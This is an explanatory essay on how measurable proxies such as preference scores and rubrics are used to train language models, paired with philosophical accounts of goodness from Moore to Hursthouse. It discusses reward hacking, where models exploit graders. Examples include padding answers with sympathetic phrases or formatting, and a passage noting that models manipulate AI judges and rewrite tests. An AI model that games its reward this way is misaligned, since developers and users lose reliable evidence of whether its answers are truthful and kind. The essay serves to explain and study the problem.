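# Observable proxies as training targets for good behaviour, and how they diverge from the values they stand for

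## What a proxy for good behaviour is and how models are trained on one

A proxy for good behaviour is something measurable that the developers of an AI system score in place of the goodness they care about. Developers use proxies in the later stages of building a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They first train the model to predict a vast amount of text, which gives it knowledge and fluency but no consistent way of treating its users. To shape its conduct, they then have the model write answers, score them, and adjust the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Nobody can directly measure whether an answer is good, so the score has to come from something easier to observe, such as which of two answers a person preferred.

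*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026), a survey of how such training goes wrong, describes it as central to steering today's language models. The survey also finds that all versions of the training share a weakness. The model gets better at whatever earns the score, and the score is a simplified stand-in for what people wanted. Truthfulness and kindness are useful test cases because they differ in how much an outsider can check. For example, anyone can look up a claim about headaches, but not whether a reply was kind.

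### One answer and the terms for judging it

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they have had a headache for three days and are frightened that it is a brain tumour. The chatbot replies that three days of pain would wear anyone down and that the fear makes sense. It adds that tumours are a rare cause of headaches, and that tension and migraine are much more common causes. It advises seeing a doctor if the pain has not eased in a few days, and getting emergency care at once for a sudden and very severe headache, or one with confusion, weakness, or fever and a stiff neck.

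The intended value is what the developer wants from the model, whether or not it can be measured. In this case, the developer wants the model to tell this person the truth and to do so kindly. A criterion is an observable feature by which people judge whether something is good of its kind. Criteria for this reply could include "says that tumours are a rare cause of headache" and "acknowledges the fear". A proxy is whatever measurable thing the developer scores or optimises in place of the intended value, such as the number of criteria met or a thumbs-up from the user.

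A criterion can be an indicator of a value or a constituent of it. An indicator tends to accompany the value without being part of it. For example, kind people often open with a sympathetic phrase, but a reply can open that way and then brush the person off. A constituent is part of the value itself, as the truth of the sentence about tumours is part of the reply's truthfulness. Indicators and constituents are harder to tell apart for kindness. Mentioning the symptoms that call for an ambulance seems to be a constituent, since caring about someone presumably includes caring about their safety, but that depends on what one means by kindness.

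A rough test of whether a feature is an indicator of a good answer or a constituent of one is to imagine adding it to a bad answer, changing nothing else, and checking whether the answer improves. Adding "I'm so sorry you're going through this" to the top of a careless reply leaves it just as careless, so the phrase is only an indicator of care. Replacing one of the reply's false sentences with a true one does make it more truthful, so true sentences are a constituent of truthfulness. The distinction matters when choosing what to reward, because training can add rewarded features to answers on a very large scale, whether or not they make the answers better.

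The discrepancy of an answer is its proxy score minus its intended value. (Wang and colleagues subtract the proxy score from the intended value and call the result the proxy gap.) The subtraction is an idealisation, because goodness has no natural unit, but it shows that a discrepancy does little harm if it is the same for every answer. For example, if a grader adds half a point to every score, the best answer still ranks first. Wang and colleagues accordingly call a reward misspecified when it fails to rank answers as the true objective would.

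### Three gaps between goodness and behaviour

One gap between a proxy and good behaviour comes from the choice of criteria. Somebody has to decide what counts as a good reply to a frightened person, and they can decide badly. If the criteria cover accuracy and sympathy but not whether the reply mentions emergency symptoms, careful grading won't correct the omission.

Even an excellent criterion can be misapplied by the grader, the person, model or program that assigns the score. A hurried grader may tick "acknowledges the fear" on seeing the word "sorry". Researchers can estimate this error by comparing graders. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checked candidate AI graders against the majority vote of a reference panel, using answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. High agreement suggests that a grader applies the criterion correctly, but not that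 the criterion is good, because the grader and the panel would also agree if both faithfully applied a bad one.

Social scientists have long had to keep these two gaps apart, and Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, borrow their four-level scheme. In the case of kindness, the background concept is all the loose senses people give the word, and the systematized concept is an explicit definition. The third level is the instrument, for instance a checklist with a grader, and the fourth is the individual measurements. Wallach and colleagues observe that machine-learning researchers appear to jump straight from the background concept to the instrument. If nobody wrote down a definition and a kindness score looks wrong, there is no way to tell whether the definition or the grading was at fault.

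The remaining gap is between the measurement and what the trained model comes to do. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses the term "objective satisfaction assumption" for the idea that a model trained to maximise a score will act so as to maximise it, and argues that this assumption fails for three reasons. A model of finite size cannot represent the ideal behaviour exactly, the training data cover only a sample of the situations the model will meet, and the training procedure stops short of the best solution available. Any one of these errors is enough to make the assumption false, and the paper argues that in practice none of them is zero.

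That is correct, but an error can be nonzero and tiny, so the argument alone gives little indication of how far behaviour will stray. The limited sample is the most worrying problem. Many different rules fit the same training data, and the score can't show which one the model has learned. Maier and colleagues give the example of an image model that learns to recognise insects partly by the foliage behind them and then fails when an insect appears on an unusual background. A chatbot might likewise get a perfect training score while learning to list emergency symptoms for headaches but not for chest pain.

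### The training loop

Training begins with a person or another model writing down what a good answer contains. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o to write 7 to 20 checklist items for each medical or scientific prompt, based on a reference answer. The model being trained, called the policy when viewed as a rule for choosing outputs, then produces several answers to the prompt.

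Next a grader applies the criteria to each answer. *MetaRubric* (2026) instructs its grader, a language model, to return an identifier, a yes-or-no verdict and a reason citing specific evidence for each criterion. The grader must require "substantive correctness, not tone, headings, or topical overlap". A separate panel supplies reference judgements and must not reward generic reassurance or unsupported certainty, which a frightened user with a headache might welcome.

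An aggregation rule combines the verdicts into a single number, the reward. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) treats the policy, the evaluator of criteria and the aggregation rule as separate components. This is helpful because any one of them can be at fault while the others work properly.

Last comes the update. A common method, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, compares each answer with the others that the policy gave to the same prompt:

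$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and the mean and standard deviation are computed over the group. The update makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more probable and those with a negative $A_i$ less probable. The developer repeats this over many prompts. In this basic form, the update uses only the reward, not the grader's written reasons.

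Developers often add a restraint. In the form that Wang and colleagues give for training on human feedback, the policy $\pi_\theta$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The second term measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually a copy from before this stage of training. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to its old habits. A small one lets it go further in search of reward. Optimisation pressure is the general name for how strongly training or selection favours high proxy scores, and $\beta$ is one of the dials that set it.

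### Three forms of the reward

A program can often check the answer to a sum or the output of a piece of code, and developers can use that check as the reward. There is no such program for kindness, and truthfulness can be checked this way only where someone already has the correct answers. Where no such check exists, developers use three other kinds of signal.

The oldest of them in chatbot training is the pairwise preference. A person reads two answers to one prompt and picks the better. Developers then fit a reward model, a second model that predicts the score an answer would get, using a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

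$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$. If $y_w$ scores 2 and $y_l$ scores 1, this probability is about 0.73. If the scores are equal, it is 0.5. Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the preference pairs.

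The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing and a score of 2 has no meaning by itself. A larger limitation is that a choice records which answer someone preferred, but not why. If people prefer the careful headache reply to a curt one, the reward model may learn to give higher scores for its information, its sympathy or its neat layout. Wang and colleagues name authoritative tone and formatting among the features that training exploits in this way, because they are easy to learn and people reliably approved of them.

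Developers can also have an AI model judge answers against written principles. Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic published in 2022, does this with principles such as honesty and harmlessness that apply to every prompt. A rubric is a written list of points by which a grader scores an answer, and it can be specific to one prompt. The survey on rubric-guided training treats a constitution as the same mathematical object as a rubric, but with less detail. A general principle such as "be kind", on its own, leaves the judge to decide whether a list of emergency symptoms is considerate or alarming. Wang and colleagues point out that developers then train the policy towards one model's approximation of human values, including that model's blind spots.

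A rubric for a single prompt leaves less to the judge. In the version that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* sets out, each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, positive for desirable features and negative for faults, and the grader's verdict $g_k$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. Dividing by the highest possible total, as the researchers did in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), gives

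$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k}$$

The table applies this to four possible replies to the headache prompt, using invented weights. The careful reply is the one described above. The blunt reply gives only the medical facts. The gentle reply is warm and accurate but omits the emergency symptoms. The soothing reply says how awful this must be and that it is definitely not a tumour.

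| Criterion | Weight | Careful | Blunt | Gentle | Soothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says tumours are a rare cause of headache | +5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Names symptoms that need emergency care | +5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Acknowledges the fear | +3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Says when to see a doctor | +2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Claims certainty the facts do not support | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total out of 15 | | 15 | 10 | 10 | −1 |
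| Reward | | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 | −0.07 |

The average reward is 0.57, so a GRPO update on these four replies would make the careful one much more likely and the soothing one much less likely, as the developer wants. It would also make the blunt and gentle replies slightly more likely, by the same amount, even though one of them leaves out information that could save a life.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, object to summed rubrics because different patterns of verdicts can earn the same reward. They replace the sum with a model that estimates an answer's underlying quality from the whole pattern of verdicts. On four sets of tasks, a small policy trained this way averaged 1.7 points more than one trained with ordinary GRPO. The method assumes that all the criteria measure the same underlying quality, so that a better answer is more likely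 to meet each of them. That seems reasonable for medical correctness, but less obviously so for a rubric that mixes truthfulness with kindness, where a reply can improve on one by getting worse on the other.

The way faults are scored matters as much as the weights. A reply that meets all four positive criteria but adds that this headache is certainly harmless scores 11 out of 15, or 0.73. That is higher than the blunt reply's score, even though everything in the blunt reply was true. *V-Rubrics* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, uses a different rule, under which a confirmed fault cancels the credit for everything else. Choosing between these rules means deciding how much false comfort a reply may contain before its strengths stop counting.

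Grading errors also change these scores. If the grader accepts "see a doctor if it gets worse" as naming emergency symptoms, the gentle reply rises from 0.67 to 1.00, matching the careful one. If it overlooks the word "definitely", the soothing reply rises from −0.07 to 0.20. The meaning of a "yes" also varies between systems. In *MetaRubric*, a "yes" on a negative item means that the fault is present, whereas *V-Rubrics* words such items so that a 1 means the answer avoided the fault. A developer who confused the two conventions would reward the model for its mistakes.

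### Testing a model and training it

Developers can use the same rubric to test a model, in which case the scores change what people believe about it, or to train it, in which case the scores change the model itself.

A proxy that correlates fairly well with good behaviour may be enough for testing. If replies that acknowledge fear are usually kinder in other ways too, then counting acknowledgements gives a fair idea of which of several models is kinder, provided that none of them was trained on the count. Once training rewards acknowledgements, a model can produce them without the other kindness that used to accompany them.

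*Autorubric* (2026) reports a small experiment in which the researchers took scores from their rubric-based evaluation tool and used them as a training reward. They took 402 instruction-following prompts with an average of 7.44 criteria each, kept a fifth for validation, and trained a small open model for 50 steps with a Gemini model as judge, at a judging cost of about $12. Criteria about style, phrasing and format improved most, while some about content and facts remained unmet. To see whether the gains depended on the judge, the researchers generated fresh answers from the original model and from the model at step 25 and had a GPT model grade them. The result was in the same direction, but they called the check inconclusive because both the answers and the judge had changed. One short run on one small model is weak evidence, but the pattern is what one would expect if training first changes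 whatever is easiest to change.

Testing can also unintentionally become a mild form of training. A developer who tests twenty versions of a model and releases the top scorer is optimising for test scores, even though no version was rewarded for its score during training.

### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement of how a measure becomes unreliable when it is used for control came from British monetary policy. Around 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, helped estimate how much money the public would want to hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for ending direct limits on bank lending. Within a couple of years, the relationship had broken down for the broad measure of money. Goodhart blamed much of this on the new policy, which had encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering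 better interest rates.

In a half-joking footnote to a 1975 conference paper, Goodhart wrote that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control. The most quoted version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities. Drawing on a formulation by Keith Hoskin, Strathern wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart was writing about statistical relationships that governments try to exploit, but Strathern's sentence covers examination results and, by extension, the rubric for a headache reply.

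The sentence does not say how a measure goes bad. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways:

- Regressional: selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors, as when a basketball team picks its players on height alone.
- Extremal: selection reaches extreme cases, where the relationship that held among ordinary ones no longer does.
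- Causal: somebody intervenes in a way that breaks the link between proxy and goal, for instance by making answers longer because good answers tend to be long.
- Adversarial: an agent with different goals exploits the proxy, as in the story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

The basketball example comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019). The length example comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which suggests that informativeness makes an answer both longer and better, so length alone does not improve the answer.

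The four kinds differ in how much they should worry a developer. Every inexact measure is subject to the regressional kind, but in Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, where the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, picking high scorers still yields better results than not picking at all, though the high scorers are less good than their scores suggest. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that how far this result extends depends on how common very large errors are. *Embedded Agency* describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply once optimisation leaves the familiar range.

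*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to the blog post in which Garrabrant first proposed the list, objects that the adversarial category is too broad and that the regressional one does not feel like what the original law was about. The second objection seems historically right. In Goodhart's case a relationship held until policymakers relied on it, whereas in the regressional case the proxy is imperfect from the start and no relationship has to break down. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that their categories do not match the original discussion.

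Leaving out the adversarial category has become harder to justify for language models. The 2022 study of reward models excluded it on the grounds that its models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. By 2026, Wang and colleagues listed manipulating AI judges and rewriting tests among the typical patterns of reward hacking, the general term for getting a high score through behaviour that the score's makers did not want.

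## Philosophical accounts of the criteria of goodness

If some observable feature were identical to goodness, rewarding it, however strongly, would never diverge from rewarding goodness. Philosophers have argued for more than a century about whether any such feature exists and, if none does, what justifies judging things by their observable features.

### Moore's open question

In *Principia Ethica*, G. E. Moore (1903) gave the argument that most later accounts try to answer. The opening chapter, *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, separates two questions that people confuse when they ask what is good. The first is which things are good. Moore thought this question had an answer, which he was happy to call a definition of "the good". The second is what goodness itself is, the quality that people ascribe to all those things. Moore answered that "good is good, and that is the end of the matter".

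Moore used "definition" to mean a list of a thing's parts and how they fit together. A horse can be defined this way, by its legs, heart, liver and so on. So can a chimaera, and someone who has never heard of one can understand that it is a lioness with a goat's head growing from its back and a snake for a tail. Nobody can explain yellow that way to a person who has never seen it. Physicists can say which vibrations of light go with yellow, but the vibrations are not what people see. Moore thought that good, like yellow, was simple, with no parts to list. He thought it was a mistake to find some other property that all good things have and conclude that this property is goodness, and he called this mistake the "naturalistic fallacy".

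His case rests on the open question argument. Suppose someone proposes that "good" means "what we desire to desire". They can still ask whether it is good to desire to desire some particular thing, and they understand the question perfectly well. They are not asking whether they desire to desire to desire to desire it. The philosopher Bruno Verbeek has set out the general argument in steps, which run roughly as follows:

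1. Suppose that "good" means the same as some other predicate N, such as "pleasurable".
2. Then anyone who asks whether a thing with property N is good shows that they do not understand the word.
3. But for every N, that is a sensible question to ask.
4. So no such N means the same as "good", and "good" is simple and indefinable.

Critics mostly attack step 3. Moore had not examined every N, and a question can feel open only because the right analysis is hard to see. For example, mathematicians did not settle on a precise definition of a continuous function until the nineteenth century. A student can sensibly wonder whether the functions that satisfy it really are the continuous ones, but that doesn't count against the definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, some philosophers still build on the argument and others dismiss it as crudely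 fallacious. In an unfinished preface to a second edition, Moore conceded faults in his first statement of the argument but defended its main point.

The student's doubt goes away with practice, whereas people who have thought about pleasure all their lives still find it sensible to ask whether a particular pleasure is good. This supports his argument, because it is decent evidence against the definitions that philosophers have proposed so far, though it doesn't prove that every possible definition fails.

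Moore also considered whether a feature could be a reliable mark of goodness without being goodness. He called such a feature a "criterion", by which he always meant an indicator of goodness and never a constituent of it. The chapter *Naturalistic Ethics* discusses the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, who thought that evolution was a guide to ethics. Moore allowed that more evolved conduct might be "a criterion, because a concomitant, of the better". A later chapter, *Metaphysical Ethics*, explains that to establish a criterion, someone would have to show separately that the feature and goodness go together in a great number of cases before relying on the feature in the few cases where it was obvious and the goodness was not.

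He doubted that anyone would gain much from this, because a person whose method was good enough for most cases could also use it on the few that were left, and would be safer doing so. That is true if direct judgement takes no time or effort. But a panel of doctors can judge a thousand answers about headaches and not a hundred million, which is why people want a criterion.

Moore's other doubt is harder to answer. He thought that no property besides goodness belongs to all good things and only to them. If he was right, every criterion of goodness fails in some cases. He also warned that even if evolution has been progress on the whole, some of the differences between the more evolved and the less evolved may not be improvements.

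### Goodness as a natural property

Moore's argument concerns meanings, but two expressions with different meanings can refer to the same thing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* gives the standard example of water and H2O. Neither concept contains the other, and chemists could sensibly ask whether water was H2O, yet water is H2O. Lanning argued in a thesis held at Adelaide that refuting every definition of "good" would not refute theories on which goodness just happens to be the same as some other property. Lanning thought such theories plausible, but added that establishing one would require vast generalisations about human beings and their predicament.

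The American philosophers Peter Railton and Richard Boyd built theories of this sort in the 1980s. Railton's "Moral Realism" (1986) begins with what is good for a single person, and identifies it with what that person would want for their actual self if they were fully informed and thinking clearly. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, so milk would upset his stomach further, while clear fluids would help. A better-informed Lonnie would want him to drink clear fluids, so they are good for him, although he doesn't know it. If he drinks some and feels better, he may want them next time, and people's desires can slowly come to match their interests through such experiences. Railton takes moral rightness to be roughly what it would be rational to want from a standpoint that counted everyone's interests equally.

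Boyd's "How to Be a Moral Realist" (1988) puts less weight on desire. Boyd takes moral goods to be the things that satisfy important human needs, such as friendship, cooperation and control over one's own life. They form a cluster because, in favourable conditions, each helps to sustain the others. Health similarly consists of many things that usually go together, and a person can lack one of them and still be fairly healthy. Boyd holds that "good" refers to this cluster of moral goods because the cluster has causally shaped how people use the word, much as water shaped the use of "water" long before anybody knew its chemistry.

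Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons objected in the early 1990s with a thought experiment about Moral Twin Earth, a planet like Earth except that a different natural property has shaped the use of the word "good". If Boyd is right, an Earthling and a Twin Earthling who argue over whether some action is good are talking about different things, just as they would be if each used "water" for a different liquid. But they seem to disagree. Realists have replied that the two might disagree about what to do even though their words refer to different properties, and that intuitions about invented planets are weak evidence about reference. The reply has some force, but realists who make it concede that there is more to the use of "good" than picking out a property.

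On Railton's and Boyd's naturalist accounts, people can learn about goodness from its signs and correct their mistakes along the way, as doctors did in learning which symptoms go with which disease. These accounts give less support to replacing goodness with a single sign. Lonnie's craving for milk is a proxy for his good, and a host who brought him milk would satisfy the craving without doing him good. On Boyd's account, an observable feature could be a real constituent of goodness, but increasing that feature alone might well damage the mutual support that held the cluster together.

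### Hare on meaning and criteria

Decades before Moral Twin Earth, R. M. Hare had drawn a different lesson from Moore. Hare (1952) argued in *The Language of Morals* that no description is equivalent to "good" because people use the word mainly to commend things. Suppose that the criteria for a good strawberry are that it is sweet and juicy. If "good strawberry" simply meant "sweet, juicy strawberry", nobody could commend a strawberry for being sweet and juicy, because calling it good would only repeat that description. Hare therefore distinguished the meaning of "good", which is the same for strawberries and motor cars, from the criteria for applying it, which differ.

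Hare illustrated the difference with a missionary who lands among cannibals and finds that they have a word for "good". The missionary applies it to people who are meek and gentle, while the cannibals apply it to people who are bold and collect many scalps. If the word meant its criteria, the two sides would merely be using it in different senses. Hare thought they were obviously disagreeing about which people to commend. It is also natural to describe the Twin Earth case as a disagreement.

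This did not make the criteria arbitrary, because they had to be applied consistently. Hare pointed out that if St Francis was a good man, then anyone exactly like him who behaved the same way in the same circumstances was also a good man. Whoever calls one thing good for having certain features must say the same of anything else that shares all its features. Philosophers call this supervenience, and it means that two answers alike in every respect cannot differ in goodness, whatever the standard.

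Geach (1956), in *Good and Evil*, objected that people often call things good without commending them, as when someone describes a man as a good burglar. Geach later added a more technical objection, which John Searle also made. Someone who says "If the advice is good, take it" has not commended the advice. Yet "good" must mean the same thing there as in "The advice is good", or nobody could infer from the two sentences that they should take the advice.

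Hare answered in 1970 that assertion works in the same way. "The door is shut" asserts something and "if the door is shut" does not, but nobody concludes that the sentence's meaning has nothing to do with asserting. The parallel is fair, but it leaves much to explain about how commending sentences combine with others. *Meaning and Deeds*, a defence of views like Hare's, observes that all sides agree that to say "That is good" is to commend something. The dispute is about whether the commending is part of the meaning.

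If Hare is right, an observable feature is a ground on which somebody has decided to commend things, and is neither identical with goodness nor evidence of it. For example, a person who decides not to say something because it is false relies on both the fact that it is false and a principle such as "never say what is false". More fact-checking helps them establish whether the statement is false, but it doesn't supply the principle.

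Hare also recognised a purely descriptive use of "good", as if in inverted commas. Geach's example is a newspaper report that the cricketer Len Hutton batted on a good wicket, meaning the kind of wicket that cricket fans would call good. A score fitted to raters' choices is about goodness only in that sense, because it predicts what those raters would commend. A reader can understand the score fully without commending anything.

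### Standards that come with the kind of thing

Geach's own view was that "good" does describe, but only together with a noun. Borrowing terms from grammar, he called "red" predicative because "this is a red book" splits into "this is a book" and "this is red". He called "big" attributive because "this is a big flea" does not split in this way. If it did, a big flea would be a big animal, since a flea is an animal. Geach argued that "good" is attributive too. If one person sees that a distant object is red and a keen-sighted but colour-blind friend sees that it is a car, they can pool what they know to learn that it is a red car. They could not learn that it was a good car by pooling separate observations that it was good and that it was a car. Geach concluded that "there is no such thing as being just good or bad", only a good or bad so-and-so.

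On this view, Moore was looking for a property that doesn't exist. Geach argued that "good" is descriptive and unambiguous, even though the features that make a knife good have nothing in common with those that make a stomach good. He compared it to "square of", which is unambiguous even though there is no single number you can multiply every number by to get its square. A number determines its square, and Geach argued that the kind of thing likewise determines what counts as a good one, regardless of anyone's tastes. Somebody who doesn't know what hygrometers are for doesn't yet know what "good hygrometer" means, but knows how to find out.

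Philippa Foot used to make the same point by holding up a torn scrap of paper in a lecture and asking whether it was good. When she offered to pass it round for a closer look, people laughed.

Pigden, in *Geach on 'Good'*, replies that "good" and "bad" have both attributive and predicative uses. A nuclear missile may be an excellent missile, yet many people think it evil, and they don't mean that it is a bad missile. Geach might answer that they mean it is a bad something else, such as a bad artefact. But either "artefact" is too general to supply a standard, or its standard is efficiency, which the missile meets. Pigden's reply seems right, and it matters for any proxy whose standard comes from a job description, because a thing can be exactly what things of its kind are supposed to be and still be a bad idea to have.

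Even so, Geach's point applies to scoring replies, because people who score them tend not to state what kind of reply they are judging. Telling a frightened person with a headache that it is definitely not a tumour may be very good reassurance, but it is bad medical advice. "Reply" specifies almost as little as "thing", so whoever scores replies has to decide what a reply of this sort is supposed to be before any feature can count for or against it. Pigden defines a good X as one that is or does, to a high or satisfactory degree, what Xs are required to be or do, and adds that the requirements may lie in the concept of an X or come from outside it. The requirements for replies mostly come from outside the concept of a reply.

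The Gifford Lectures' *Instrumental and Technical Goodness* ascribes instrumental goodness to things like knives, watches and cars, which have a purpose because of the kind of thing they are. Goodness in human beings is much harder to explain, as Geach admitted. Foot's *Natural Goodness* (2001) tries to solve this problem, starting with plants and animals. "Owls see in the dark" describes how owls live, and it stays true even if a few owls cannot. It also supplies a standard, because an owl that sees badly at night has something wrong with it. Not every typical feature supplies such a standard. The blue patch on a blue tit's head may play no part in its life, and if so, a blue tit without one is merely unusual.

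Foot argues that moral goodness has the same structure. A wolf that eats with the pack but does not join the hunt is defective as a wolf, because wolves live by hunting together. Human beings live by getting others to do things without force, so they need to be able to rely on each other's word. Foot gives the example of the explorer Miklouho-Maclay, who had promised a servant never to photograph him. When the man fell asleep one day, Maclay kept his promise, although he could have taken the picture without anyone knowing. Breaking the promise might have done no harm, but it would still have been a defect in Maclay, for the same sort of reason that not joining the hunt is a defect in the wolf.

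Critics object that biology is a poor source of moral standards, since aggression and cheating may also be part of how human beings have typically lived. Foot replies that her standards concern what individuals of a species need to live well as members of that species, not what helped their ancestors reproduce. John McDowell raised a deeper difficulty by imagining a wolf that acquires reason. The wolf can now ask why it should do what wolves need, and the answer that wolves need it no longer seems to settle the question. This is Moore's open question in another form. Foot answers that the question cannot appeal to a standard of practical reason prior to the virtues, because there is none. On her view, acting well already means giving due weight to other people's needs and one's own promises. This answer will not satisfy readers who think of reason as the efficient pursuit of whatever one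 happens to want.

On Foot's account, honesty is part of what makes a person good, and observable facts about human life explain why. This standard does not automatically apply to something that leads no life of its own, such as a reference book. Artefacts are judged by what people need them for. People need truth from anything they consult, so truthfulness still applies fairly well. It is less clear that kindness does, because people value being treated kindly partly because it means someone cares about them.

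### Thick concepts

Truthfulness and kindness are more specific than "good". They are what Bernard Williams called thick concepts, which describe and evaluate at once, as "kind", "cruel" and "selfish" do, unlike thin concepts such as "good" and "wrong". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that a bad act is selfish only if the agent gives priority to himself or herself over others. Williams said that thick concepts are "guided by the world", because whether they apply depends on the facts, and "action-guiding", because where they apply there is often a reason to do something.

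Hare noticed the same contrast in 1952. Croom, in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, quotes him as saying that the evaluative meaning is primary in "good" but secondary in words like "tidy" and "industrious". When the criteria for a good car change, people still use "good" to commend. The descriptive meaning of "industrious" stays fixed, so a person who thinks hard work is overrated can call a colleague industrious without meaning it as praise.

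Foot used thick concepts to attack the idea that facts never entail values. She argued in 1958 that anyone who accepts that a remark causes offence by indicating a lack of respect must also accept that it is rude, which is a criticism. The usual reply applies the same inference to "lewd", a word whose values many people reject. It would be odd if anyone who agreed that something was an overt sexual display had to call it lewd and so condemn it. Defenders of Foot can answer that a word can apply even when someone refuses to use it. A dried plum is still a prune even if the person eating it hates the word "prune". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the outcome depends on whether the evaluation is part of the meaning of such words or only of the way people use them.

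Under Foot's kind of inference, observable features come closer to settling whether a statement is truthful than whether it is kind. If someone took care to find out the facts and then said only what they believed, it seems safe to infer that they were truthful. The philosopher Frank Jackson even suggests that it may be vague whether "honest" is an evaluative word at all. But acknowledging another person's fear and speaking gently does not safely show that someone was kind, since they might have been trying to get off the phone. McDowell has argued that no list of non-evaluative features could ever settle whether a concept like kindness applies.

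But the more purely descriptive "truthful" is, the less it settles about whether being truthful is good. A man who tells a murderer where the victim is hiding has been truthful, but it is very doubtful that he did well. With kindness, the difficulty comes earlier, in deciding whether an act was kind. Once people agree that it was, they usually agree that there was something good about it.

Whether the two virtues are constituents of goodness or signs of it depends partly on one's ethics. A utilitarian, who judges acts by the happiness they produce, will treat both as useful habits and so at best as signs. Foot counts them as part of being a good human being. Moore falls somewhere in between. The last chapter of *Principia Ethica* ranks affection between people among the greatest goods, while his chapter on conduct treats rules of duty mainly as means to good results. The view that both are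 constituents fits ordinary judgement better. Most people would say that a friend who lies to them is a worse friend for it, even if the lie does no harm and they never find out.

If such features are constituents of a good answer, their values need not simply add up. Moore held that the value of a whole may differ from the sum of the values of its parts, and he called such wholes organic. For example, a true remark about someone's illness is part of what makes a doctor's advice good, but the same remark makes a taunt worse. A feature may therefore fail the rough test of adding it to a bad answer to see whether the answer improves, and still be a constituent that adds value only in combination with certain other features. Moore's point also counts against any rubric that gives truth and sympathy fixed weights and sums them, since this assumes that each is worth the same whatever else the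 answer contains.

### Virtue rules

Rosalind Hursthouse uses thick concepts to guide action. In *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), she argues that an action is right if it is what a virtuous person, acting in character, would do in the circumstances. Critics objected that this gives no guidance to anyone who is not already virtuous. Hursthouse replied that every virtue yields an instruction, such as "do what is honest", and every vice a prohibition, such as "do not do what is cruel". She called these v-rules. They are numerous because there are many words for virtues and vices.

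One objection is that people need judgement to apply such rules. "Do what is kind" is not much use to someone who can't tell what would be kind. Hursthouse replies that the rules of other theories also take judgement. Applying "Do no harm", for example, requires judgement because a surgeon cuts people open and a friend may hurt someone by telling the truth. She does not consider the need for judgement a flaw. There are teenage prodigies in mathematics but not in practical wisdom, as one would expect if living well takes experience that no set of instructions can replace.

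The rules also seem to conflict. For example, honesty may require telling someone a painful truth while kindness requires keeping quiet. Hursthouse thinks many of these conflicts are only apparent, because concealing such a truth is not kind. A reply that hid emergency symptoms from a frightened reader to avoid upsetting them, for instance, would not be kind. She accepts that some conflicts are real and that a few have no good resolution. Her argument that the conflict is only apparent is convincing when people need the information to act, but less convincing when a dying man asks whether his estranged son ever forgave him.

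V-rules differ in kind from checklist items. Someone who knew nothing about ethics could check whether a response meets the item "Names symptoms that need emergency care". A V-rule such as "Do what is kind" names the value itself and leaves whoever applies it to judge what is kind. Because the rule demands the value directly, it cannot diverge from it, but it also gives an observer nothing to measure.

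### Acting honestly and increasing honesty

Hursthouse's rules require people to act honestly, not to bring about as much honesty as possible, and the two aims can conflict. For example, a teacher who wants honest pupils might invent a story about a boy who was expelled for cheating. Telling the story would be dishonest, even though it might well lead to more honesty overall.

*After Orthogonality*, a recent essay in The Gradient, builds a theory of rational action around this difference and applies it to AI. Its slogan is "promote x x-ingly", which means, for example, that to care about honesty is to promote honesty honestly. The essay contrasts this with an approach it associates with effective altruism, in which an agent picks a goal and then looks for the most effective means.

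The essay's main example is research mathematics. The mathematician Terence Tao has written that good mathematics of one sort, such as an elegant proof, tends to lead to good mathematics of other sorts. The essay treats this as evidence that the different kinds of excellence belong together and are worth caring about for their own sake, though someone who thinks in terms of goals might infer that the elegance is merely a means to the later results. The essay's view resembles Boyd's cluster of goods that sustain one another, but Boyd was describing what is good for people, while the essay describes how they reason.

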